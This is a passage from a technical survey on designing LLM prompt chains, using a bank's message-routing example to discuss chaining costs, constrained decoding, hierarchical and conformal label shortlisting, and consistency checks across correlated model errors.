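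Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a clear benefit from chaining on a different kind of problem, in which models chose between answering a multiple-choice question and refusing. In the riskiest setting, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost eight, and a refusal scored zero, so answering made sense only if the model was at least 89% sure. The chain used separate stages to answer the question, estimate the model's confidence in that answer, and decide whether to answer or refuse, while the single prompt asked for all three steps in one call. The table shows average scores for six models, where 1 means every question was answered correctly.

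| Questions | High risk (+1/−8), single prompt | High risk, chain | Low risk (+8/−1), single prompt | Low risk, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 medical exam questions | −0.60 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,531 questions on general subjects | −0.39 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 448 graduate science questions | −3.43 | −1.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

When mistakes were heavily penalized, the chain did much better. It hardly changed how many questions the models got right, but it made them far more likely to calculate whether answering was worth the risk. On the medical questions, the share of decisions that included this calculation rose from 4% to 42%. Still, the chain scored below zero on two of the three sets, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero. When the penalty was small, even a random guess was worth making, and the chain did slightly worse because the models sometimes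 refused to answer. The six models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help with the calculation.

The same study also tested whether the confidence stage should receive the first stage's reasoning along with its answer. With the answer alone, the models judged their own accuracy better, and the final score was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer can evidently mislead the stage meant to check it, much as a faulty draft harms a second attempt. So it makes sense to give a checking stage the original question but not necessarily the earlier stage's reasoning.

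The evidence from report writing is much weaker. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) compared a three-stage chain with a single prompt for writing a digest of one month's education research. The single prompt failed in three of six runs. The chain succeeded in its only run, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate, but a chain that fails half the time would have an even chance of the same result. The chain's digest scored 0.507 for word overlap with a digest written by one expert, and the successful single-prompt runs averaged 0.486.

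The published prompts also required different kinds of output. The chain presented its summary of each theme in turn and then added a short conclusion, while the single prompt prohibited a breakdown by theme. Two of the three failures were such theme summaries without the final synthesis. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether chaining made the difference.

### When splitting a task is worth its cost

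There is a general reason to expect a chain to do worse than a single call. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context, then

> information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

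Anyone with the full context *C* could write the message *M* and then proceed as the next stage would, so the best possible use of *C* is at least as good as the best possible use of *M*. A re-grounded stage receives both, so this inequality gives no reason for it to do worse than a stage with *C* alone. The losses that remained after re-grounding in the mathematics experiments must have other causes, such as how the models used the information they had.

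Tran and Kiela also tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. They gave each system the same total number of reasoning tokens, since chains often look better only because they use more. At 500 tokens, single calls averaged 39.0% accuracy and sequential chains 37.6%. The single call was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned.

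The inequality concerns the best possible use of a context, and real models fall short of that when the context is long. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this into a rule for when to split a task into stages. In a simplified version, a task has *n* steps, and in a single call the material left by each earlier step adds *x* to the loss at the current step. In a chain with one step per stage, each stage starts with a short context, but each handover adds a loss *h*. If each loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, losses add up over the steps, and a small loss is almost equal to the chance of failure.

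Step 2 has one earlier step behind it, step 3 has two, and so on, so the single call loses an extra *x* · (1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)), which equals *x* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The chain has *n* − 1 handovers and loses *h* · (*n* − 1). Splitting pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

> n > 2h / x

In an example from Anchan and Sen, an agent checks a ledger, and every earlier transaction in its context raises the chance of failure by about 0.2 percentage points (*x*). If each handover between stages adds a loss of about 2.1 points (*h*), splitting the task helps from 22 transactions onward. If the handover loss is about five points, the threshold rises to 52. If a long context does no harm, *x* is zero and splitting never helps, which agrees with Tran and Kiela. Handing over after every step is often too frequent. For long tasks, the best number of steps per stage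 is about the square root of 2*h*/*x*, or four to five in the example.

The numbers in that example are illustrative, but the researchers also tested the theory by having gpt-oss-20b work through computer-generated ledgers. Some entries canceled an earlier transaction and identified it only by number, so a handover note had to include the right amounts. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell with context length and with each handover, and predicted that a chain with five transactions per stage would do better on ledgers of 10 or more transactions. The chain did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with a success rate within nine points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they confirmed the chain's advantage on long ledgers but not the length at which it begins.

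The value of *x* depends on what counts as a failure. In another experiment, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of answers without the required final line rose from zero to 25.5%. Those answers usually had the right number elsewhere, but software that looks for the final line would count them all as failures. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might be a simpler fix than splitting the task, though the researchers did not try it.

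Chains can raise scores substantially when the context is long and the task divides naturally. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to follow several investors' transactions through long price tables. A chain designed by experts, with separate calls for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because the model failed too often even with a short context. Automatically designed chains raised scores by at most 6.6 points.

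Handover losses can also be close to zero if the message contains everything the next stage needs. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. They gave each call one step, passed on the complete position of the disks and took a vote at every step. If each handover had carried even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing needed information, the run would almost certainly have failed. In most tasks, the complete state is harder to fit into a short message.

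The bank's task is at the opposite extreme, because a customer's message is only a dozen words long. A single call can easily hold it along with all the labels and actions, so *x* is practically zero. The bank may still want separate stages so that it can inspect the department and issue type, but it shouldn't expect them to improve accuracy. If it keeps the chain, it can add the message to stage 3's prompt, which makes the prompt only slightly longer, but stage 2 would still have the same choice of labels.

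## Restricting the labels a later stage may choose

Stage 2 of the bank's chain must answer with an issue type, which keeps malformed answers out of the software. It must also pick that issue type from the list for the department that stage 1 chose. This second restriction makes the choice easier, but it also meant that stage 2 could not choose "duplicate charge" after stage 1 wrongly answered "Cards".

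### Forcing a valid label

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%. Suppose stage 1 gives "Payments" a probability of 50%, "Cards" 30%, and the other 20% to sentences such as "This looks like a matter for Payments". If the software blocks the sentences, "Payments" rises to 62.5% and "Cards" to 37.5%, so malformed answers disappear but the wrong department also becomes more likely.

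Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking invalid tokens cannot lower accuracy as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer is still allowed. Let *Z* be the share of probability that remains after blocking, multiplied over all the tokens of the right answer. In the example it is 0.8. Then

> chance of the right answer with blocking = chance without blocking / Z

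Because *Z* is never more than 1, restricting the labels cannot lower the probability of the right answer as long as that answer is allowed. If it is not allowed, its probability becomes zero, whatever probability the model originally gave it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested models on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning, constraining the final answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in all six models they compared.

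*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports large losses in accuracy when software forced small models, most of them with fewer than 3 billion parameters, to answer in a fixed format. On a set of short reasoning tasks, this constrained decoding raised valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, whether the prompt merely described the format or the software enforced it, but 91.5% of the entries were correct with the description and 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations that a calendar program would accept, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

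The proof suggests that blocking invalid output did not cause this loss by itself, since there was hardly any to block. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt's wording or the exact layout the decoder required. *The Format Tax* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that constrained and unconstrained decoding differ little when both use the same prompt, so most of the loss must arise earlier, for instance when the prompt asks for a format. Ray's advice to "reason free, constrain late" fits both results. The bank could let stage 2 reason in ordinary sentences and constrain only the label at the end.

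Constrained decoding can also hide signs of an earlier mistake. Without the constraint, stage 2 might answer "duplicate charge", which is not on the Cards list, and a developer could trace the problem back to the choice of department. With the constraint, stage 2 returns "replacement card not working", which looks like any other answer.

### Choosing a branch before a label

The bank's labels form a small tree, with departments as branches and issue types as leaves. Top-down classification starts at the root, picks a branch, and then chooses only among the labels on that branch, level by level, until it reaches a leaf. According to *MDAF* (2026), a paper on classifying foreign-policy texts, a prompt that defines hundreds or thousands of labels can take up tens of thousands of tokens and make a model much less accurate. According to the same paper, errors may build up from level to level in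 a very deep tree.

In a strict tree, where each label sits on one branch, a wrong branch can never lead to the right leaf. The rescue rate *r* in the two-stage formula is therefore zero, and only the first term remains:

> final accuracy = accuracy of the branch · accuracy of the leaf when the branch is right

Top-down classification helps only if the easier choice of leaf makes up for the cases lost to a wrong branch. Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on 1,800 research abstracts and 1,800 Amazon product reviews. The labels for the abstracts were seven fields divided into 136 topics, and those for the reviews were product categories in three levels, with 309 at the lowest. They compared top-down classification with two methods that offered every label at once. One listed only the leaves,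 such as "Alzheimer's Disease", and the other gave the full path, "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease". The table shows accuracy at the lowest level, with the average number of prompt tokens per item in parentheses.

| Items and number of worked examples in the prompt | All leaves | All full paths | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, none | 39.3% (833) | 40.1% (1,249) | 40.5% (784) |
| Abstracts, 20 | 43.4% (6,327) | 41.6% (6,822) | 43.7% (11,755) |
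| Products, none | 25.7% (1,337) | 49.1% (3,354) | 43.6% (511) |
| Products, 20 | 39.2% (3,425) | 53.2% (5,575) | 49.0% (6,473) |

On the abstracts, the three methods were about equally accurate. Without examples, top-down classification found the right field less often than choosing from the list of leaves did (61.6% against 67.7%), but it found the right topic more often once the field was right (65.2% against 58.1%), so the two differences almost canceled out.

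On the products, top-down classification did far better than the list of bare leaves. Listing the full paths did better still, although it offered the same categories as the list of leaves in a longer prompt. So the shorter list of options cannot be the main reason top-down classification beat the bare leaves. A likelier reason is that a product category is hard to interpret without the name of the category above it.

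Top-down classification used the fewest tokens without examples, because its prompts left out most labels. With 20 examples it used the most, because every call repeated the examples. It also needs two or three sequential calls per item, while the other methods need one.

Older models seem to have had more trouble with long lists. *Retrieval-style In-Context Learning for Few-shot Hierarchical Text Classification* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on abstracts from the same collection. Without examples, the model's F1 score was 55.4 when it chose labels level by level and 26.7 when it was given all the paths at once. GPT-4o mini showed almost no such gap, although these F1 scores also give credit for the field and so are not directly comparable with the accuracies above. Current models may gain even less from a shortened list of a few hundred labels.

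Chen and colleagues also used retrieval to shorten the list. Their software found the three most similar labeled abstracts and offered only labels on the current branch that were attached to at least one of them. With one labeled abstract per topic to search, this raised the score to 68.9, from 60.4 when the whole branch was offered. Like a wrong branch, however, a retrieved shortlist can exclude the right label, which happens when none of the three abstracts has it.

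### HCRE, a tree with checks at every level

*HCRE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for relation extraction across documents that adds a check before each step down the tree. The model receives two names, such as a person's and a company's, along with passages from several documents, and must state how the two are related. The standard test set, CodRED, has 277 possible relations, including "no relation".

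The researchers had GPT-4o sort the relations into a tree with five levels. Below the root, the tree divides into "valid relations" and "no valid relation". The valid relations then divide into subject areas such as politics and finance, then into groups by the kinds of things they connect, and finally into single relations. On average, a node has 5.5 options below it. A relation can appear in several places ("significant person" is under both politics and creative works), so the tree has 676 leaves for 277 relations.

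A version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained for the task then works down the tree. At each level, it picks its best and second-best options. The software then makes three new lists. The first replaces the best option with the options below it, the second does the same for the second-best option, and the third replaces both. The model chooses again from each list. If at least two of the three choices are the original best option or an option directly below it, the model moves down to that best option. Otherwise, the software removes the best option and repeats the process with the rest.

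The bank could check stage 1 in this way. The choices below are invented.

| List | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cards, Payments, Accounts | Cards, with Payments second |
| Cards replaced | Lost or stolen card, replacement card not working, forgotten PIN, Payments, Accounts | Payments |
| Payments replaced | Cards, duplicate charge, unknown payment, transfer not received, Accounts | Duplicate charge |
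| Both replaced | The six issue types above, Accounts | Duplicate charge |

None of the three choices supports Cards, so the software removes it and the model chooses between Payments and Accounts. The method helps here because the model sees "duplicate charge" before it chooses a department. It is a narrow form of checking whether different routes lead to the same answer.

The researchers scored the results with micro F1, which measures whether the model named the right relation, and binary F1, which measures only whether it recognized that some relation exists.

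| Method | Micro F1 | Binary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of relations | 38.14 | 41.43 |
| Tree without checks | 37.66 | 47.28 |
| Tree with one alternative list | 39.37 | 49.63 |
| Tree with three alternative lists | 45.35 | 58.19 |

The tree alone did not help the model name the right relation, and its micro F1 was slightly lower than the full list's. Its binary F1 was higher, perhaps because the first level is a separate question about whether there is any relation. With the three-list check, the tree scored higher than the full list on both measures.

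Ma and colleagues also found that at level 4, where the model names the relation, an earlier wrong branch led to a wrong answer in 68.69% of cases without checks and 35.14% with checks. They do not state which cases they counted, but the figures make sense only for the 2,558 cases with a real relation. The full set has 40,740 cases, 94% of them without a relation, and a model that got the first level right in only about a third of all cases could not have reached the scores above.

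If so, most of the wrong branches came from a single decision. Without checks, the model answered "no valid relation" in 65.36% of the cases that did have a valid relation. With checks, it did so in 27.33%. The checks made little difference after the first level. About 90% of the cases that passed it correctly were still on the right path two levels later, with or without checks. The cases that the checks corrected at the first level may have been harder, which could hide some of the benefit at later levels. Even so, the bank might get most of the gain by checking only stage 1.

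The gain also depended on the model. The full method raised micro F1 over the full list by 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.4 for Gemma2-9B, but only 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a test with single documents, it raised Llama's F1 from 60.8 to 61.6.

The checks took 152,663 calls for the 40,740 cases, while the full list took one call per case. The checks used shorter prompts, so the average time per case rose only from 0.21 to 0.29 seconds. The increase would probably be larger in a task where most items go all the way down the tree, because most cases here should end at "no valid relation". Ma and colleagues did not test the full-list model with a similar number of calls, for instance by taking a vote over several answers, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

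### Conformal prediction

Picking a given branch of a tree always removes the same labels, however confident the choice. Conformal prediction instead keeps more labels when the model is less certain. It keeps enough for the correct label to remain in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. This share is called the coverage.

The method needs a score for each label, such as the probability the model gives it, and a set of calibration examples with known answers. Suppose the bank has 99 messages with known departments and wants 95% coverage.

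1. It runs the model on the 99 messages and writes down the score of the correct department for each one.
2. It sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the fifth lowest as its threshold.
3. For each new message, it keeps every department whose score is at least as high as the threshold.

If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct department is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with their scores. The correct department is removed only if its score falls in one of the five positions below the threshold, so it has a 95% chance of staying on the list.

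Suppose the threshold is 0.08. If the model gives Cards 0.55, Payments 0.40 and Accounts 0.05, the bank keeps Cards and Payments. If the model gives Payments 0.97 for a clearer message, the bank keeps only Payments. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but poor scores produce longer lists. With random scores, the bank would have to keep about 95% of all labels.

Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, used conformal prediction to shorten the list of options in multiple-choice questions. The model answers once, the software keeps the options that pass the threshold, and the model answers again from the shorter list. The first answer stands if no options are removed or fewer than two remain. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on academic questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and choices between software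 tools. Each test had versions with 4, 10 and 15 options, which gave 27 combinations of model, test and number of options.

They tried scores from the models' own probabilities and from a small neural network they had trained to produce short lists. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over nine combinations, with the range in parentheses.

| Options | Model's own scores | Trained scores |
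|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 (−1.2 to +0.8) | +0.4 (−0.9 to +2.0) |
| 10 | +1.5 (−1.3 to +3.5) | +2.9 (+0.5 to +4.3) |
| 15 | +1.9 (−0.5 to +6.4) | +3.0 (+0.3 to +7.2) |

With only four options, few could be removed, so there was little to gain. None of the losses was statistically significant. The largest gain was in choosing among 15 software tools, where trained scores raised Llama-3's accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7%.

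Shortening a list can also save money with little change in accuracy. In a chain that writes database queries, Vishwakarma and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide which tables to describe to GPT-4. The average number of tables fell from 7.3 to 2.7, and the cost of 200 queries fell from $7.10 to $3.89. Accuracy was 32.0% with all tables and 32.5% with the shortlist, although the shortlist had all the necessary tables in only 92% of cases.

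### When a shorter list pays

If a shortlist has lost the right answer, the model cannot get the question right, so

> accuracy with the shortlist = coverage · accuracy on questions that keep the right answer

Suppose accuracy was 60% with the full list and coverage is 95%. To match that accuracy with the shorter list, the model must correctly answer 63.2% (0.60/0.95) of the questions whose correct label is still on it. At 90% coverage it would need 66.7%, and at 80% coverage 75%.

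The same calculation works for a tree, where coverage is how often the model chooses the right branch. On Yoshimura and Kashima's product reviews, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini chose the right top-level category 84.7% of the time. To match the 49.1% accuracy of the full paths, it would have needed to get 58% of those products right at the lowest level, but it got about 51% right.

How hard it is to reach 63.2% depends on which questions lose their right answer. If they are a random 5%, the model was getting 60% of the remaining questions right before, and must improve by 3.2 points. If they are all questions the model would have missed anyway, its 60 correct answers out of 100 were all among the 95 remaining questions. Its accuracy on those questions was already 63.2%, so any improvement is a net gain.

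The second situation applies when a model shortens a list by its own probabilities and then answers again. The threshold cannot remove the model's first choice and keep another option, because the first choice has the highest probability. With the models' own scores, any losses must therefore come from questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong when asked again. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that the small losses in their experiments could come from removing the right option, but this cannot explain the losses with these scores, because the model had not chosen that option in the first place.

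In the bank's chain, however, narrowing the labels can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Stage 1 picks the department without seeing the issue types, and stage 2 might well have chosen "duplicate charge" from the full list.

### Several rounds and misleading averages

If a chain shortens the list more than once, coverage compounds as per-step accuracy does. The middle column below shows the final coverage when each round keeps the right label 95% of the time and losses are independent. The last column shows the coverage each round would need for the final coverage to be 95%.

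| Rounds | Final coverage at 95% per round | Needed per round for 95% at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 99.5% |

Higher coverage means longer lists, so each extra round of shortening helps less. Vishwakarma and colleagues, who tested only one round, also warn that reusing the same calibration examples in every round can invalidate the guarantee.

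Even in a single round, 95% is an average over all questions. When Gemma-2 answered academic questions with 15 options, using its own scores, overall coverage was 94.6%, but two-option shortlists contained the right answer only 69.0% of the time. The average was high largely because 41.7% of the lists kept all 15 options, which always included the right answer. Two-option lists were the least reliable in this test, though a developer might take one as a sign that the model has nearly settled the question. With the trained scores, two-option lists contained the right answer 94.1% of the time.

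Average coverage can also hide failures on rare labels. Suppose 2% of the bank's messages are about stolen cards, and the shortlist never includes that label. Overall coverage is still 95% if coverage for all other messages is 96.9%. The bank could set a separate threshold for each label, using only calibration messages that have that label. At 95% coverage, the method has to keep a label on every shortlist if it has fewer than 19 such messages.

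The guarantee also depends on new messages resembling the calibration messages. If the bank launches a new card or customers start reporting a new kind of fraud, the old threshold may remove the right label much more than 5% of the time. The bank could not detect this from the output, so it would have to keep labeling a sample of recent messages and checking how often the shortlist contains the right label. Vishwakarma and colleagues did not test rare labels or changed data.

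### Keeping the right label within reach

The simplest remedy for the bank is to stop narrowing the list. A few dozen issue types fit into one prompt, and Yoshimura and Kashima's results suggest writing them as full paths, such as "Payments > duplicate charge". The department that stage 1 chose could stay in the prompt as a suggestion. The software could take the final department from the path that stage 2 chooses, so the department and issue type in the record would match.

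If the full list is too long, a label can appear in more than one branch. The bank can put "duplicate charge" under both Cards and Payments, as the HCRE tree does with many of its relations. If stage 1 has often sent a label's messages to the wrong department, that label belongs on that department's list too. Overlap makes the lists longer, though, and helps only with confusions that someone has anticipated. When stage 1 is unsure about a particular message, the software can instead merge the lists of the two most likely departments, or go further and weigh the candidates by their probabilities.

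A "none of these" label lets stage 2 reject the whole list, which matters most when constrained decoding leaves it no other way to do so. The label needs testing, because a model may use it too often. In HCRE without checks, the model apparently chose "no valid relation" for about two-thirds of the cases that did have a valid relation. It had been trained on data in which 94% of cases had no relation, so a model without such training may do this less often.

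The chain also needs somewhere to send a rejected message. HCRE can try another option on the same level, but it never returns to a higher level. The bank's software could return the message to stage 1 with Cards removed from the choices, and pass it to an employee if the second department does not fit either. This adds calls only for the messages that stage 2 rejects. It does not help when a message fits a wrong label well enough for stage 2 to accept it.

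Finally, a chain can stop at a branch when it cannot choose a leaf. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) extended conformal prediction to trees, so that the answer can be a whole branch. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) does something similar for structures in which a label can belong to several branches, and keeps the coverage guarantee. For an unclear message, the bank's stage 2 might return "Payments, type unknown". Stage 3 could not safely choose a refund from that label, but it could ask the customer what had happened if the bank added a question to its list of actions.

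## Checking a prediction by more than one route

The bank could find a message's issue type by running its chain, or by showing a model the message with every issue type and asking for the answer directly. If the chain returns "replacement card not working" and the direct call returns "duplicate charge", at least one is wrong, and the software can detect this without knowing the right answer.

A pathway is a route from input to answer, defined by its prompts, the order of its steps and its model. A consistency check runs the same input through two or more pathways and treats disagreement between their answers as a sign of error. Pathways tend to share mistakes that come from parts they have in common, so the errors a check can reveal depend on how the pathways differ.

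| What differs | Errors the check can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random choice of words | Slips that occur on some runs | Mistakes that recur on every run |
| Wording of the prompt, or order of the options | Answers that depend on phrasing or position | Mistaken beliefs |
| Order of the steps | Early choices that ruled out the right answer | Misreadings of the message itself |
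| A direct answer against a chained one | Information or labels lost between stages | Misreadings that both routes share |
| The model | Quirks of one model | Misconceptions common to many models |

The bank could change the order of the steps, for example, by first choosing an issue type from the full list and then looking up its department. HCRE's alternative option lists are a small check of this kind.

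Where the pathways split also matters, because resampling the last stage cannot expose a wrong label that every sample inherits. Suppose stage 1 has wrongly answered "Cards" for the customer with the double charge, and the software then runs stage 2 twenty times. Every run chooses from the Cards list, so all twenty may answer "replacement card not working".

Repeating the whole chain helps expose a mistake in stage 1 if that stage's answer varies between runs. If it answers "Cards" on 60% of runs and "Payments" on the other 40%, five full runs will include both answers about 91% of the time. If it answers "Cards" on 98% of runs, five runs will include both answers only about 10% of the time. The bank needs a route that differs in more than its random choices to expose such a consistent mistake.

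### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two pathways choose among five labels, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of messages and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If wrong answers are also spread evenly over the four wrong labels, then when both pathways are wrong, they pick the same label a quarter of the time, or on 1% of all messages. They therefore agree on 65% of messages, and when they agree, they are right 64/65, or 98.5%, of the time.

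Now suppose each pathway is still right on 80% of messages, but both are right on 75% and both give the same wrong answer on 10%. They then agree on 85% of messages, and the agreed answer is right in only 75/85 of those cases, or 88.2%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Same wrong answer | 1% | 10% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 10% |
| Two different wrong answers | 3% | 5% |
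| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.5% | 88.2% |

Disagreement between the pathways exposes 95% of each one's mistakes when their errors are independent, but only half when their errors are shared. The pathways also agree more often when their errors are shared (85% of messages against 65%), so a developer who judged the system by its rate of agreement would prefer the worse check.

### How often models make the same mistake

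In the second case, both pathways are wrong on 15% of messages and give the same wrong answer on 10%, so when both are wrong, they agree 67% of the time. Real models come close to this rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

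The overlap can be larger in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since the weaker models' answers counted as much as the best model's.

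These figures compare different models. Two prompts for the same model probably share more errors, because they have the same training behind them.

A different model is therefore a better check than a second prompt, but the improvement may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

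> false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.4, false agreement is 10.4%. Lowering *ρ* to 0.3 reduces it to 8.8%, while lowering both error rates to 15% cuts it to 7.4%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce false agreement more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

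Gorbett and colleagues measured this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that derive a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between models from different families than between models from the same family.

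They also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite in separate calls, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those two answers are consistent with each other, so they can't be told apart from correct ones without knowing the right answer.

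*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a limit on what adding more models can achieve. If all the models are wrong on the same share *β* of questions, a method that picks one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − *β* of all questions. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, which makes *β* 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so pairwise measurements can underestimate how often a large group of models will all fail together.

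### Self-consistency and prefix consistency

The best-known consistency check, self-consistency, varies only the random choice of words. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. A model works through the same problem several times, and the software returns the most common final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 33.8% of a set of science olympiad problems with a single attempt and 50.0% with a vote over many attempts.

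Developers often also use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using data from a graduate course in which 53 people each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to one of these questions agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

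Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them. When the answer options were shuffled, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of 48 questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 35%, so part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A few questions may have had the wrong answer on file, which would make the models look worse than they were.

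Agreement was a more reliable sign of a correct answer when GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step. It got 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 39% when it answered directly. Ding did not test models trained for reasoning in the main study, so the 48% figure may not apply to them.

Prefix consistency, which Iwase and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tests each attempt separately. The software keeps the first 75% of the model's written reasoning and has the model write the rest again. If the model reaches the same final answer, that answer gets more weight in the vote.

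Checking a prediction by more than one route works because right answers come back more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Across the 20 combinations of model and problem set, right answers came back 45% to 96% of the time and wrong ones 14% to 62%, and right answers came back more often in every combination.

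A simple case shows how this can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Suppose a problem has only two candidate answers, and a share *π* of the attempts reach the right one. Let *r*ᶜ be the chance that a right answer returns and *r*ʷ the chance that a wrong one does. When the regenerated answer differs from the first, each candidate gets the same small vote, and the two cancel out. Only the answers that returned matter, so with enough attempts the right answer wins if π · *r*ᶜ is greater than (1 − π) · *r*ʷ, which rearranges to

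> π > rʷ / (rᶜ + rʷ)

For GPT-OSS-120B on the olympiad problems, right answers returned 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. At those rates, if a problem had only two possible answers, the right one could win with just over 25% of the attempts, whereas an ordinary vote would require more than 50%. Real problems have more than two possible answers, so these thresholds are only a guide.

In the version that did best on hard problems, an answer that reappeared counted eight times as much as one that appeared only once. The main benefit of prefix consistency was that it saved tokens. It needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to get 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting eventually reaches, even counting the regenerated text. On the olympiad problems, ordinary voting with GPT-OSS-120B needed about 2.5 million tokens per problem to reach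 that level, and prefix consistency needed about a twentieth as many.

The method gave little or no benefit in two of the 12 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, where a single attempt was already almost as good as a vote. It also requires access to the model's full reasoning, which many commercial services hide, and Iwase and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science. In a prompt chain, it misses the same kind of error that resampling does. If stage 2 reasons about a message with only the Cards list in its prompt, the regenerated ending depends on the same list, so a wrong answer may return every time.

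### Comparing the stages of a single run

Another kind of check compares the outputs of different stages in the same run. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) presents CHARM, a framework for monitoring systems that answer questions by looking up documents. Mishra argues that a check of the final output misses inherited errors because each stage's output follows sensibly from the wrong input it received. In the bank's chain, a new card is a reasonable response to "replacement card not working", so comparing stage 3 with stage 2 would not reveal the error, but comparing stage 3 with the customer's message might.

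CHARM calculates three warning scores after each stage:

- A small language model estimates whether the stage's output follows from the documents found at the start.
- A second program converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the meaning has drifted between stages.
- A third tracks the main model's confidence and raises the score if confidence jumps above its earlier level.

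The software adds the scores with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and stops the run if the total reaches 0.55. No single score can contribute more than 0.4, so at least two must be raised to stop the run. Because the first document may be wrong, CHARM also compares later outputs with a summary of the three best search results.

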